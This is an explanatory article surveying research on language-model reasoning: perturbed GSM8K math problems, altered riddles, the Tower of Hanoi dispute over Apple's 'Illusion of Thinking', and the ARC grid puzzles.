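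These comparisons do not measure the value of running code, because every harness that METR used allowed it. That value may be large. If the agent with a 1% error rate per step could detect and repair nine out of ten of its errors, its effective error rate would be 0.1%, and it would complete 0.999³¹⁸ = 73% of the 318-step tasks instead of 4%. Running code makes many such repairs possible because the computer reports the errors, and it also helps models with deep logic puzzles. The model still has to understand the error message and find a better solution, so success depends on both the model and the software.

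Agents do less well when nothing reports their mistakes. In OSWorld 2.0, they devoted less than 7% of their activity to recovering from errors and repairing them. A program that crashes produces an error message, but an expenses form will usually accept a plausible wrong amount, so the agent has to check the amount against the receipt to find the mistake.

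## Familiar problems with changed numbers and wording

Leading models could reproduce some of SWE-bench's fixes from memory, and any published test carries the same risk. So researchers have changed the numbers, names or wording in familiar questions and checked whether models still answer them correctly. A model that works out its answers should do about as well on an equivalent version of a problem as on the original. Many models did worse, but some of the changes also made the questions harder or ambiguous.

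### Seeing a question and seeing many like it

Contamination (test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data) lets a model score well by recalling answers. A model that has only seen thousands of similar questions can't do this, but it may have learned the usual form of solution and go wrong when a familiar-looking question needs a different solution.

GSM8K is a set of school math word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. It has 7,473 problems that developers may legitimately train on and 1,319 that serve as the test, and both sets are public. In one problem, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the task is to find how many pages he writes in a year (3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624).

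In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested how much of models' performance was specific to GSM8K. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from a language model, and matched them to the old ones in number of steps and size of answer. People shown one new problem among four old ones picked it out 22% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. Under a time limit, people solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old.

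The worst models scored about 8% lower on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every model size. The strongest models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, did about equally well on both sets. Even Phi-2, which scored 6% lower on the new problems, solved over half of them, so it was not just recalling answers.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test, since models tend to assign more to text they have trained on. Models that assigned it more probability tended to lose more accuracy on GSM1k, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The developers of one family of models had found a few GSM8K problems in its training text, yet those models lost almost no accuracy. Another model lost a lot despite assigning the test a fairly low probability, perhaps because its later training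 had covered the kinds of solution that GSM8K needs. Contamination therefore does not always inflate a score, and training on similar material may inflate a score even without contamination.

### GSM-Symbolic

In October 2024 researchers at Apple published the best-known test of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). They turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates. In one question, a collection of 62 toys contains 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and the rest are bouncy balls. The task is to find the number of bouncy balls, which is 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14. The template replaces names and numbers with variables, and a program fills them in so that the answer is still a sensible whole number. The researchers made 50 versions of every question, giving 50 tests of 100 questions each, and ran 25 models on them.

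Scores varied from test to test, although all 50 required the same steps. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15. Changing only the names caused less variation than changing the numbers. Of the 25 models, 22 also scored lower on average than they had on the original questions, though sometimes only trivially.

The researchers then made the questions longer. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. A harder version lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which reduces the total to $24. The hardest version also takes 25% off bills above $10, which reduces it to $18.

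Most models lost far more accuracy when the researchers added a clause that looked relevant but was not. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

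| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Some models did no better even when given eight solved versions of the same question without the clause, though a few weaker ones improved a lot. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models try to reproduce steps they have seen in training rather than reason logically. But two extra clauses did not lower the score of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and that result already fitted their conclusion poorly.

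### How much of the variation was chance

In ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Desi Ivanova and two colleagues point out that scores would vary like this for anyone who occasionally slips. If a model answers each of 100 questions correctly with probability p, its score has a standard deviation of

√(100 × p × (1 − p)).

Gemma2-9B averaged 79%, so chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. The actual figure was lower, at 3.0, probably because some questions are easy for the model in every version and others are hard in every version.

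Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that a solver who understands a question should answer every version correctly, particularly when only the names differ, and that Gemma2-9B did not. This is a fair standard for reliability, but an occasional failure does not show that the successes came from pattern matching, since a person who understands a problem can also miscopy a number.

The evidence for lower averages is not much stronger. Ivanova and colleagues found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, while one, Llama3-8B, did significantly better. Two of these four results are doubtful, because Apple's table gives Llama3-8B and Gemma-7B the same averages and spreads as their instruction-trained versions. The models taken together showed some decline, but the evidence for it was weak.

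The templates also tended to use larger numbers. The toy question's answer was originally 14, but its template allows only answers from 85 to 200. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic in this question right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole test, but it comes from a single template, which can't represent all 100.

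Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) settled much of this in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* by retesting 20 of the models and allowing for the difficulty of each question. Only eight models performed significantly differently on the new versions of the questions. The new versions did contain larger numbers, and allowing for that removed the effect in four of the eight.

Długosz and colleagues then varied the prompt to find out what had gone wrong. Phi-2's losses disappeared when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, so its difficulty was probably arithmetic. Gemma-2B's disappeared when it first listed the given quantities, which suggests that it had been mixing up which number belonged to what. Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral were the only models for which they found no better explanation than patterns learned in training. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion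 parameters and date from 2024 or earlier, so the study corrects the original claim but does not describe current models.

### Clauses that may not be irrelevant

Chance cannot explain the irrelevant-clause results, because the analysis in ICLR Blogposts found a significant fall for every model. Some doubt remains about whether the clauses were really irrelevant. In one of Apple's examples, the clause plainly was. Liam buys school supplies at today's prices, and the question mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. He owes $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. Another example is less clear. Ten loaves cost $90 and ten muffins $30, and the question asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer is $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39, and a reader might well wonder why the question mentions the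 donation if it makes no difference.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this explanation in March 2026 on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its irrelevant-clause questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 questions. With all 945 clauses, scores fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the clauses truly irrelevant. For example, it kept a clause about four boys in a group being siblings of some of the girls, but removed one in which three of a player's baskets were later ruled to be worth two points instead of three, which could easily change the total.

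On the 117 remaining questions, the models lost between zero and two points. They included the version of GPT-4o that was current when Apple's paper appeared, so the improvement came from clearer questions, not newer models. But 117 questions are too few to rule out a small effect. A language model also selected the clauses, and it may have kept the ones that language models most easily ignore. It kept 12% of them, whereas a second model would have kept 36%. Liam's bill shows that o1-preview, at least, sometimes used a detail that could not matter. Still, most of the fall that made GSM-Symbolic famous may have come from models treating everything mentioned in a maths question as relevant, as pupils often can.

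### Multiple-choice questions without the right answer

In *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026) made recall almost useless by replacing the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. In the MMLU question about the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, this change would remove "appeal to ignorance", and a model would have to reject each of the other fallacies.

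Accuracy fell by between 10% and 93% across 16 models. Several large, widely used models did worse than random guessing. Lack of knowledge alone should produce scores near chance, so something must have drawn these models to wrong options. They may have picked the remaining option most closely associated with the question, or learned from real exams that "none" is rarely right. Accuracy fell much less for models trained to reason, but it did not reliably fall less for larger models than for smaller ones. Translating the questions between English and Spanish made almost no difference, so the models were not depending on the exact wording.

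However, the altered question is not equivalent to the original. A student can recognise the right term without knowing the other three well enough to rule them out. Part of the fall in scores therefore reflects missing knowledge, but how much is unknown without results from people.

### New logic problems in Chinese

Old logic tests have become too easy to reveal much. Three leading models each scored at least 97% on three of the tests used in *HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers therefore collected 228 new problems in Chinese from undergraduates who had studied logic. Language models rewrote these into 195 longer problems, each with more cases to consider, misleading details and several sub-questions. Logic programs computed the answers, and a human expert oversaw the checks.

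Seven models, all at their highest reasoning settings, scored between 84% and 90% on the students' problems and between 45% and 78% on the rewritten ones. Every model lost at least 12 points. The rewritten problems were meant to be harder, and the scoring was also stricter, because a model had to get all of a problem's sub-questions right, an average of 4.7. The drop resembles the fragility that Apple reported, but these differences may explain some of it.

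| Model | Students' problems | Rewritten problems | Sub-questions of the rewritten problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.8% | 77.6% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.5% | 74.2% | 88.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.6% | 57.9% | 81.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.3% | 45.6% | 67.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 answered a larger share of the sub-questions correctly than of the students' original problems, so the all-or-nothing scoring rule can account for their entire loss. GLM-5.3 still lost 20 points when each sub-question counted separately, so the rule cannot explain its whole loss. However, the model also ran out of space before answering in about a sixth of its attempts.

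### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) applies the distinction to reasoning. It defines a model as competent at a kind of problem only if the model applies the rule correctly to every instance, whatever the size or wording. A test can show that a model fails this standard but can never prove that the model meets it. The standard is stricter than Chomsky's, since a speaker who gets lost in a very long sentence may still know the grammar.

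Jiang and Zhai also distinguish between misreading a problem and reading it correctly but failing to derive the conclusion. A model that excludes small kiwis from the count has misread the question, even if it subtracts them correctly. If it instead adds 44, 58 and 88 and gets 180, it has understood the question but made an arithmetic error.

Their test uses lines of 4 to 1,024 people. The model reads statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", in shuffled order, and must decide whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. A second version rewords some of the statements in the form "Bob is behind Amy" and shuffles them again.

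With 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 answered about 73% of the questions correctly. But it got both versions right in only 57% of pairs, one version in 33% and neither in 10%. Changing "in front of" and "behind" to "left" and "right" reduced its accuracy on the first version from 93% to 71% across all lengths. It answered yes to 78% of these questions, although the correct answer was yes for half.

Reasoning before answering removed nearly all of these errors. On problems with up to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 averaged 77% on the first version with its reasoning switched off. At its high reasoning setting, it averaged 99.9% on that version and 99.4% on the reworded version. With 2,048 people, it scored 94% on the first version and 65% on the reworded version. Length may not be the only reason for the drop, because the researchers also changed how they presented the statements at that size.

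Jiang and Zhai acknowledge that a wrong yes or no does not show whether the model misread a statement or reasoned badly from it. The task may not need a chain of reasoning. Each person at an end of the line appears in only one statement, so if Amy appears only once, in front of someone, she must be at the front of the whole line. A model could fail by not finding that statement among a thousand.

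*HyperLogic* offers better evidence on this point, because another language model sorted the wrong answers by cause. Between 50% and 64% of each model's errors came from missing possible cases or including impossible ones, and between 12% and 26% from misreading a rule or condition. On those long problems, models more often failed to work out what the rules implied than misunderstood the rules themselves. On the irrelevant-clause questions, misunderstanding seems to be the more common error.

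### Altered riddles, for models and people

Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that they would not expect such variable scores from a pupil who understood the mathematics, but they tested only models. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, gave the same questions to nine models and 100 people. They took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the trick was no longer needed. In one riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, which is possible because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish and have one each, so there are four people and the old answer is wrong.

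The models solved 84.9% of the original riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones, while people solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones. In 91% of their errors on altered riddles, the models had treated the riddle as a trick question. Taking the riddle literally accounted for 58% of people's errors on the originals.

| Solver | Original riddles | Altered riddles | Originals recalled almost word for word |
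|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |

The last column comes from a memory test in which each model saw the first 40% of a riddle and had to continue it. The more accurately a model continued a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Contamination hurt performance on the altered riddles because the remembered answer interfered with answering the changed question. But Gemini 3.1 Pro remembered as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still solved most of the altered ones, so a model can know the familiar answer and notice that the question has changed.

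The comparison with people is uneven because Fascendini and colleagues excluded people's answers to riddles they already knew, while many of the riddles were probably in the models' training data. People who knew a riddle well might also blurt out the old answer to an altered version, so the study does not show that people don't make this mistake.

It also tested only quick answers. The prompt asked for an answer and a one-sentence explanation, and no model used its extended reasoning mode. GPT-5.4 made far fewer mistakes on Jiang and Zhai's problem about a line of people when it reasoned first, and reasoning first might also reduce mistakes on altered riddles.

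## The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Lengthening a problem's solution while keeping its rules the same is a harder test than changing its names or numbers. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models increasingly large puzzles and found that beyond a certain size the models failed every time. Apple published the paper in June 2025, and it drew newspaper coverage and a quick series of rebuttals. Some of the objections were correct, but none explains away the failure on the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle at the centre of the argument.

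### Four puzzles of adjustable size

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move three disks, the solver moves the top two to the spare peg (three moves), then the largest disk to its destination (one move), then the other two on top of it (three moves). The same method works for any number of disks. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so N disks need 2ᴺ − 1 moves.

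| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks to another peg | 2ᴺ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers in a row with one gap | (N + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents across a river | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rebuild two stacks of blocks as one mixed stack | Roughly proportional to N |

In River Crossing, no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat held two people for puzzles with two or three actor-agent pairs and three people for larger puzzles.

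The researchers chose puzzles partly because they suspected contamination in mathematics tests. Models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although people did better. With puzzles, the researchers could also set the difficulty exactly and have a program check every move. One illegal move made a solution wrong, but a Tower of Hanoi solution did not have to be the shortest possible.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3, the ordinary model it was built on. It also tested o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

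### The collapse

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and they wrote much less. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest, both kinds failed, even when the ordinary models could use as many tokens as the reasoning models on repeated attempts (a pass@k comparison).

Claude with thinking solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. R1 still succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks, but its accuracy collapsed at nine. The models failed much sooner on River Crossing. With three pairs, Claude typically made an illegal move by about the fourth crossing.

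The chains of thought grew longer as the puzzles grew, but they became shorter near the point of collapse, although the models mostly had plenty of tokens left. This shortening was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. On easy puzzles, Claude often wrote a correct solution early and then went on to try wrong ones. It found the correct solution late on medium puzzles and didn't find one on the hardest.

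Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt. They expected this to help, since following a method should take less work than finding one, but the models failed at about the same puzzle size as before. The researchers concluded that reasoning models' problem-solving abilities do not generalise beyond a certain complexity.

### A joke with some good points

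The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), blamed the models' failures on the design of the experiments. Alex Lawsen had Claude Opus do most of the writing. After the paper spread widely, Lawsen admitted that it was a joke, meant as obvious satire (Kellogg, 2025, *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*). Marcus dismissed the paper as full of errors in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. Its objections could still be correct even though it was a joke, and Apple's revised paper answers the main ones.

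Lawsen's first objection was that the models ran out of tokens. At about 10 tokens a move, 15 disks would take 327,670 tokens, five times the limit, and Apple has since removed all results for more than 12 disks. But eight disks take only 2,550 tokens. An early version of the rebuttal put the maximum at six or seven disks because it wrongly assumed that the models wrote out the whole list of moves again at every step. Lawsen's corrected formula gives a maximum of 12 or 13 disks, well above the number at which the models' performance collapsed.

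The rebuttal's fallback argument was that models stop early by choice. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, made a serious version of this argument. According to The Decoder, he considers it good judgement for a model to write less when the alternative is thousands of error-prone steps. This could explain the shorter chains of thought but not the wrong moves, because a list that was merely cut short would contain no illegal moves. With eight disks, the first mistake usually came around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks it came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves.

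The objection about River Crossing was right. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, and Apple had marked the models wrong for failing to get them across. In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues drop these sizes, calling them less suitable for testing planning without plainly admitting that they were impossible. They reply that the models already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

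Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. There were too few trials for reliable statistics, but nobody in the dispute seems to doubt the result. Apple replies that such programs are probably in the training data, and that a teacher who asks students to integrate by hand learns nothing from a student who uses software. A model may well have recalled the program, so writing it is weak evidence of reasoning. But it does show that the model had access to the method, so the model must have failed at carrying it out.

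This also suggests why putting the method in the prompt did not help, since the models probably knew it already. To answer this criticism, Apple repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again found no improvement. However, the method it supplied was to try every possible move in turn and go back after a dead end. A model following it would still have to search for the solution, so the experiment did not test whether models can follow a fixed series of steps.

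Lawsen also made a smaller point about Blocks World. The prompt asked for the shortest solution, which can be far harder to find than a solution of any length, although Apple's checker accepted any valid solution. The prompt in the revised paper no longer asks for the shortest one.

### The replication

Dividing the work into stages tests more directly whether answer length causes the failure. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, making ten attempts at each setting. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position the model had reached. The Decoder reported that this worked reasonably well up to seven disks and collapsed at eight. Each answer was short, so the output limit cannot have been the cause. When two copies of the model took turns, they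 did worse and began to struggle at four disks, mostly making legal moves but repeating them in loops.

The River Crossing results were very different once the researchers left out the impossible puzzles. Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. (The paper's abstract gives the figure as more than 100, but 100 was the largest number tested.) The puzzle is easier than it sounds, because the model can repeat one pattern once it has found it. Two pairs cross together and one pair rows back, and no crossing breaks the rule because every actor stays with the right agent. Each round trip gets one more pair across, so the solution takes 98 round trips and a last crossing, or 197 moves. Since Gemini could repeat the pattern for nearly 200 moves, a long list of moves is not enough by itself to make it fail.

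The hardest settings were four and five pairs with a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves solve the puzzle. Gemini had little trouble when the boat held two, the size Apple used for three pairs. The very early failures in Apple's tests therefore look like a weakness of particular models rather than of reasoning models in general.

### How small errors add up

A sudden collapse does not require a sudden loss of ability, because errors compound here as they do in an agent's long tasks. If a model gets each move right with probability p, whatever happened before, it completes a puzzle with N disks with probability

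p^(2ᴺ − 1).

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move | 99.99% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.01% | 2% | 66% |

Each extra disk roughly squares the success rate, so the rate falls steeply even though the model is no worse at any single move. R1's results fit this pattern. Its 18.2% success rate with eight disks corresponds to 99.3% accuracy per move, which would give a success rate of only 3% with nine disks. At that rate, a model would fail 25 times in a row more than 40% of the time.

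Other results do not fit a constant error rate. If the first mistake comes around move 40, the model is getting about 2.5% of moves wrong. At that rate it would solve the five-disk puzzle less than half the time, yet Claude almost always solved it. Claude also sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, though it got through more than 100 moves with ten. The error rate per move must therefore rise with the size of the puzzle. When the researchers made R1 always pick the most probable token, it collapsed at eight disks, one disk earlier than before, so random choice of tokens did not cause the collapse.

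Compounding errors cannot explain the River Crossing results. A model with 99.9% accuracy per move would complete 11 moves 99% of the time. To fail half the time, a model would have to get about one move in 16 wrong, and Claude typically failed within four moves. Legal crossings are hard to find because each one changes who is together on both banks and in the boat. Shojaee and colleagues print part of a chain of thought about the two-pair puzzle in which Claude writes that the rule is unclear, then wrongly identifies a problem with a crossing. They suspect that larger versions of the puzzle are rare on the web. If so, the models did badly because the puzzle was unfamiliar, which supports Apple's view that their skills do not generalise well.

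### One move at a time

Asking for each move separately can show where the errors occur. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models one position and the best strategy for the puzzle, then asked for the next move and the resulting position. The models saw none of the earlier moves and had no tools. Apple was involved in this study too.

On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong no more than 8% of the time at any step. Errors at that rate would still ruin the 4,095-move solution for 12 disks, but asking the model several times at each step and taking the most common answer would correct most of them. Even if every step had an error rate of 8%, the majority of 15 independent answers would be wrong only about six times in a million, and the model would complete the 12-disk puzzle 97% of the time. Pushkin and Abbé describe earlier work by Meyerson and colleagues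 that used a similar method on the Tower of Hanoi and completed a million steps without an error.

Voting does not fix the errors in Checker Jumping, because they are concentrated on a few hard steps. With 12 or more checkers of each colour, o4-mini got some steps wrong more than half the time, so more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. For GPT-5.2, this began at 15. Different models had trouble with largely different steps, so the difficulty comes from the models more than from the puzzle.

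The models usually chose the right move and then miscopied the board. At the hardest steps, o4-mini tended to leave one R out of a long row of Rs, and GPT-5.2 tended to add a B. Such slips are less likely in the Tower of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number. Pushkin and Abbé got past the hard steps by having the model write eight moves ahead from several nearby positions and comparing the results. With 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini finished 76% of the time using this method, but never when it took each move in isolation.

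Miscounting a row of identical letters is a bookkeeping error. Apple's tests could not distinguish such errors from bad choices of move, since both end in an illegal move. Pushkin and Abbé's results are also limited, because they ran o4-mini and GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort.

### Deep problems with and without code

If the models know the method but cannot carry it out reliably, letting them run a program should help. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio tested this in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), using randomly generated logic problems, which are very unlikely to be in any model's training data.

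Each problem has a hidden formula made of many terms. Each term has its own switch and uses three of 12 yes-or-no inputs. It fires if the switch is on and all three inputs are yes. The output is 1 if an odd number of terms fire and 0 otherwise. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 rows of data, and must identify which of the 220 possible sets of three inputs the next term uses.

To do this, it has to work out how many of the known terms fire in each row. If three fire and the output is 0, the next term must have fired too, making four. Miscounting by one reverses the conclusion. About half the known terms fire in any row, so with 127 known terms there are roughly 2,000 to check.

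| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol with code | Claude Opus 4.8 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Both models ran at high reasoning effort. Sol lost four further attempts at the greatest depth to server errors. Without code, both models' success rates ended up close to that of guessing.

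A constant error rate would produce roughly this decline. A model that checked each term with 99.9% accuracy would get every check right 79% of the time with 15 known terms, 13% with 127 and 2% with 255. The two models together scored 80%, 3% and 0.5%. The comparison is approximate, because a model could get one row wrong and still answer correctly, and it might not check every row. But the scores fell faster than a constant error rate predicts, as they did on the Tower of Hanoi.

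Koplow and colleagues then checked whether the benefit came from running the program or just from having it. They let two smaller Qwen models solve one step with code, then left the successful program in the prompt for the next step but didn't let the models run it. Accuracy fell to 0.4% or less, about the same as guessing, and up to three revisions did not help. The result resembles Apple's finding that giving models a written method did not improve their performance, and in this task the method was certainly the right one.

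In Apple's revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues ask how anyone can expect a model to write complex code if it cannot reliably carry out a series of steps. Yet on these problems, the models wrote code that worked almost every time at depths where they almost always failed without it. Planning a calculation and performing it are evidently separate skills for models, as they are for people.

Chan had argued that it makes little sense to judge a model without the tools that ordinary chatbots already have. This is reasonable for someone who wants a correct answer, but less helpful when no program can do the repetitive part of a task, such as keeping track of a long argument about a contract. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, takes the opposing view in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* and wants an AI system to apply an algorithm reliably,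 whether or not anyone calls this reasoning.

### Newer models

Apple's tests used models from early 2025. Chan points out in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* that researchers had claimed to find basic limits of language models before, and that larger models had since overcome many of them. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's. All six solved the Tower of Hanoi at the two easiest levels. At the fourth level, every model except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 collapsed.

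GPT-5 Pro was among the models that collapsed, yet it lasted longest on Checker Jumping and was far ahead on a test of logical formulas. A single limit on the length of reasoning would not produce such different rankings from puzzle to puzzle. "Collapse" in this study also includes unfinished answers and answers that the checking program could not read, so the results do not show how many models made a wrong move.

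Google's models did better on Blocks World. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeeded, and that their chains of thought grew in proportion to the complexity of the plan. In Apple's tests, the chains of thought had shrunk as the problems got harder. For each block they needed, the Gemini models listed the blocks on top of it and dealt with those in order, which is close to a systematic search.

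Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI goes further, calling Apple's results wrong in Quanta Magazine. He attributes them to a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and says models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. The article gives no test results to support this. Subbarao Kambhampati, a specialist in AI planning at Arizona State University, thinks instead that Apple found a limit on how many steps a model's training lets it follow, and that newer models have raised this limit, though unevenly.

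A training quirk could disappear completely, whereas a limit that has moved should reappear on larger problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model than GPT-5.5, solved every logic problem with 15 known terms and almost none with 127 when it could not run code, which favours Kambhampati's view. But these problems are not Apple's puzzles, and Bubeck may have been referring only to chains of thought becoming shorter as the puzzles got harder.

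## Coloured-grid puzzles, right answers and wrong rules

The Tower of Hanoi comes with its rules, so it tests whether a model can follow them. In the puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the solver has to work out the rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. Language models failed nearly all of these puzzles until late 2024, and by 2026 the best were solving more than 90%. But when researchers asked models to state the rule as well, some right answers came with a rule the designers had not intended.

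### Learning a rule from a few examples

François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced ARC in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, with up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver then gets the first grid of a new pair and must produce the second, with every cell correct.

One puzzle comes from ConceptARC, a simpler set in the same format. Each starting grid contains several coloured shapes at different heights, and its partner is the same grid with the highest and lowest shapes removed. Someone who notices this can apply the rule to any number of shapes, whatever their size or colour.

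*On the Measure of Intelligence*, the paper in which Chollet introduced the puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. He wanted to measure this because a high score on an ordinary test may only show how much a system has stored. The puzzles therefore require only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is and what "inside" means. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), giving each puzzle its own rule prevents memorisation, and giving only a few examples prevents a system from finding the rule through statistics.

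The design allowed some shortcuts. The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations.

### The o3 preview

GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved 5% in 2024. That December, OpenAI let the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, test a preview of its reasoning model o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results at two levels of computation:

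| Attempts per puzzle | Score | Time per puzzle | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 1.3 minutes | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 13.8 minutes | $4,560 |

The costs are uncertain because ARC Prize worked them out a year later from the price of another model, o3-pro. A person would solve a puzzle for about $5. Each attempt used about 56,000 tokens at both levels, so the extra computation went into more attempts rather than longer ones. Using about 172 times the computation raised the score by 12 percentage points.

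OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of ARC's public training puzzles. The test puzzles were different, so o3 could not simply recall the answers, but it may have learned what kinds of rule to expect. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training and could not tell how much the training had helped. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version.

Chollet still called the result a genuine breakthrough. He thought earlier models could only retrieve procedures stored in training, while o3 could combine them into new ones. He guessed that o3 searched through many possible chains of thought while another model judged them. If he was right, this process would fit Nwadike and colleagues' definition of reasoning.

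### Harder puzzles, then games without instructions

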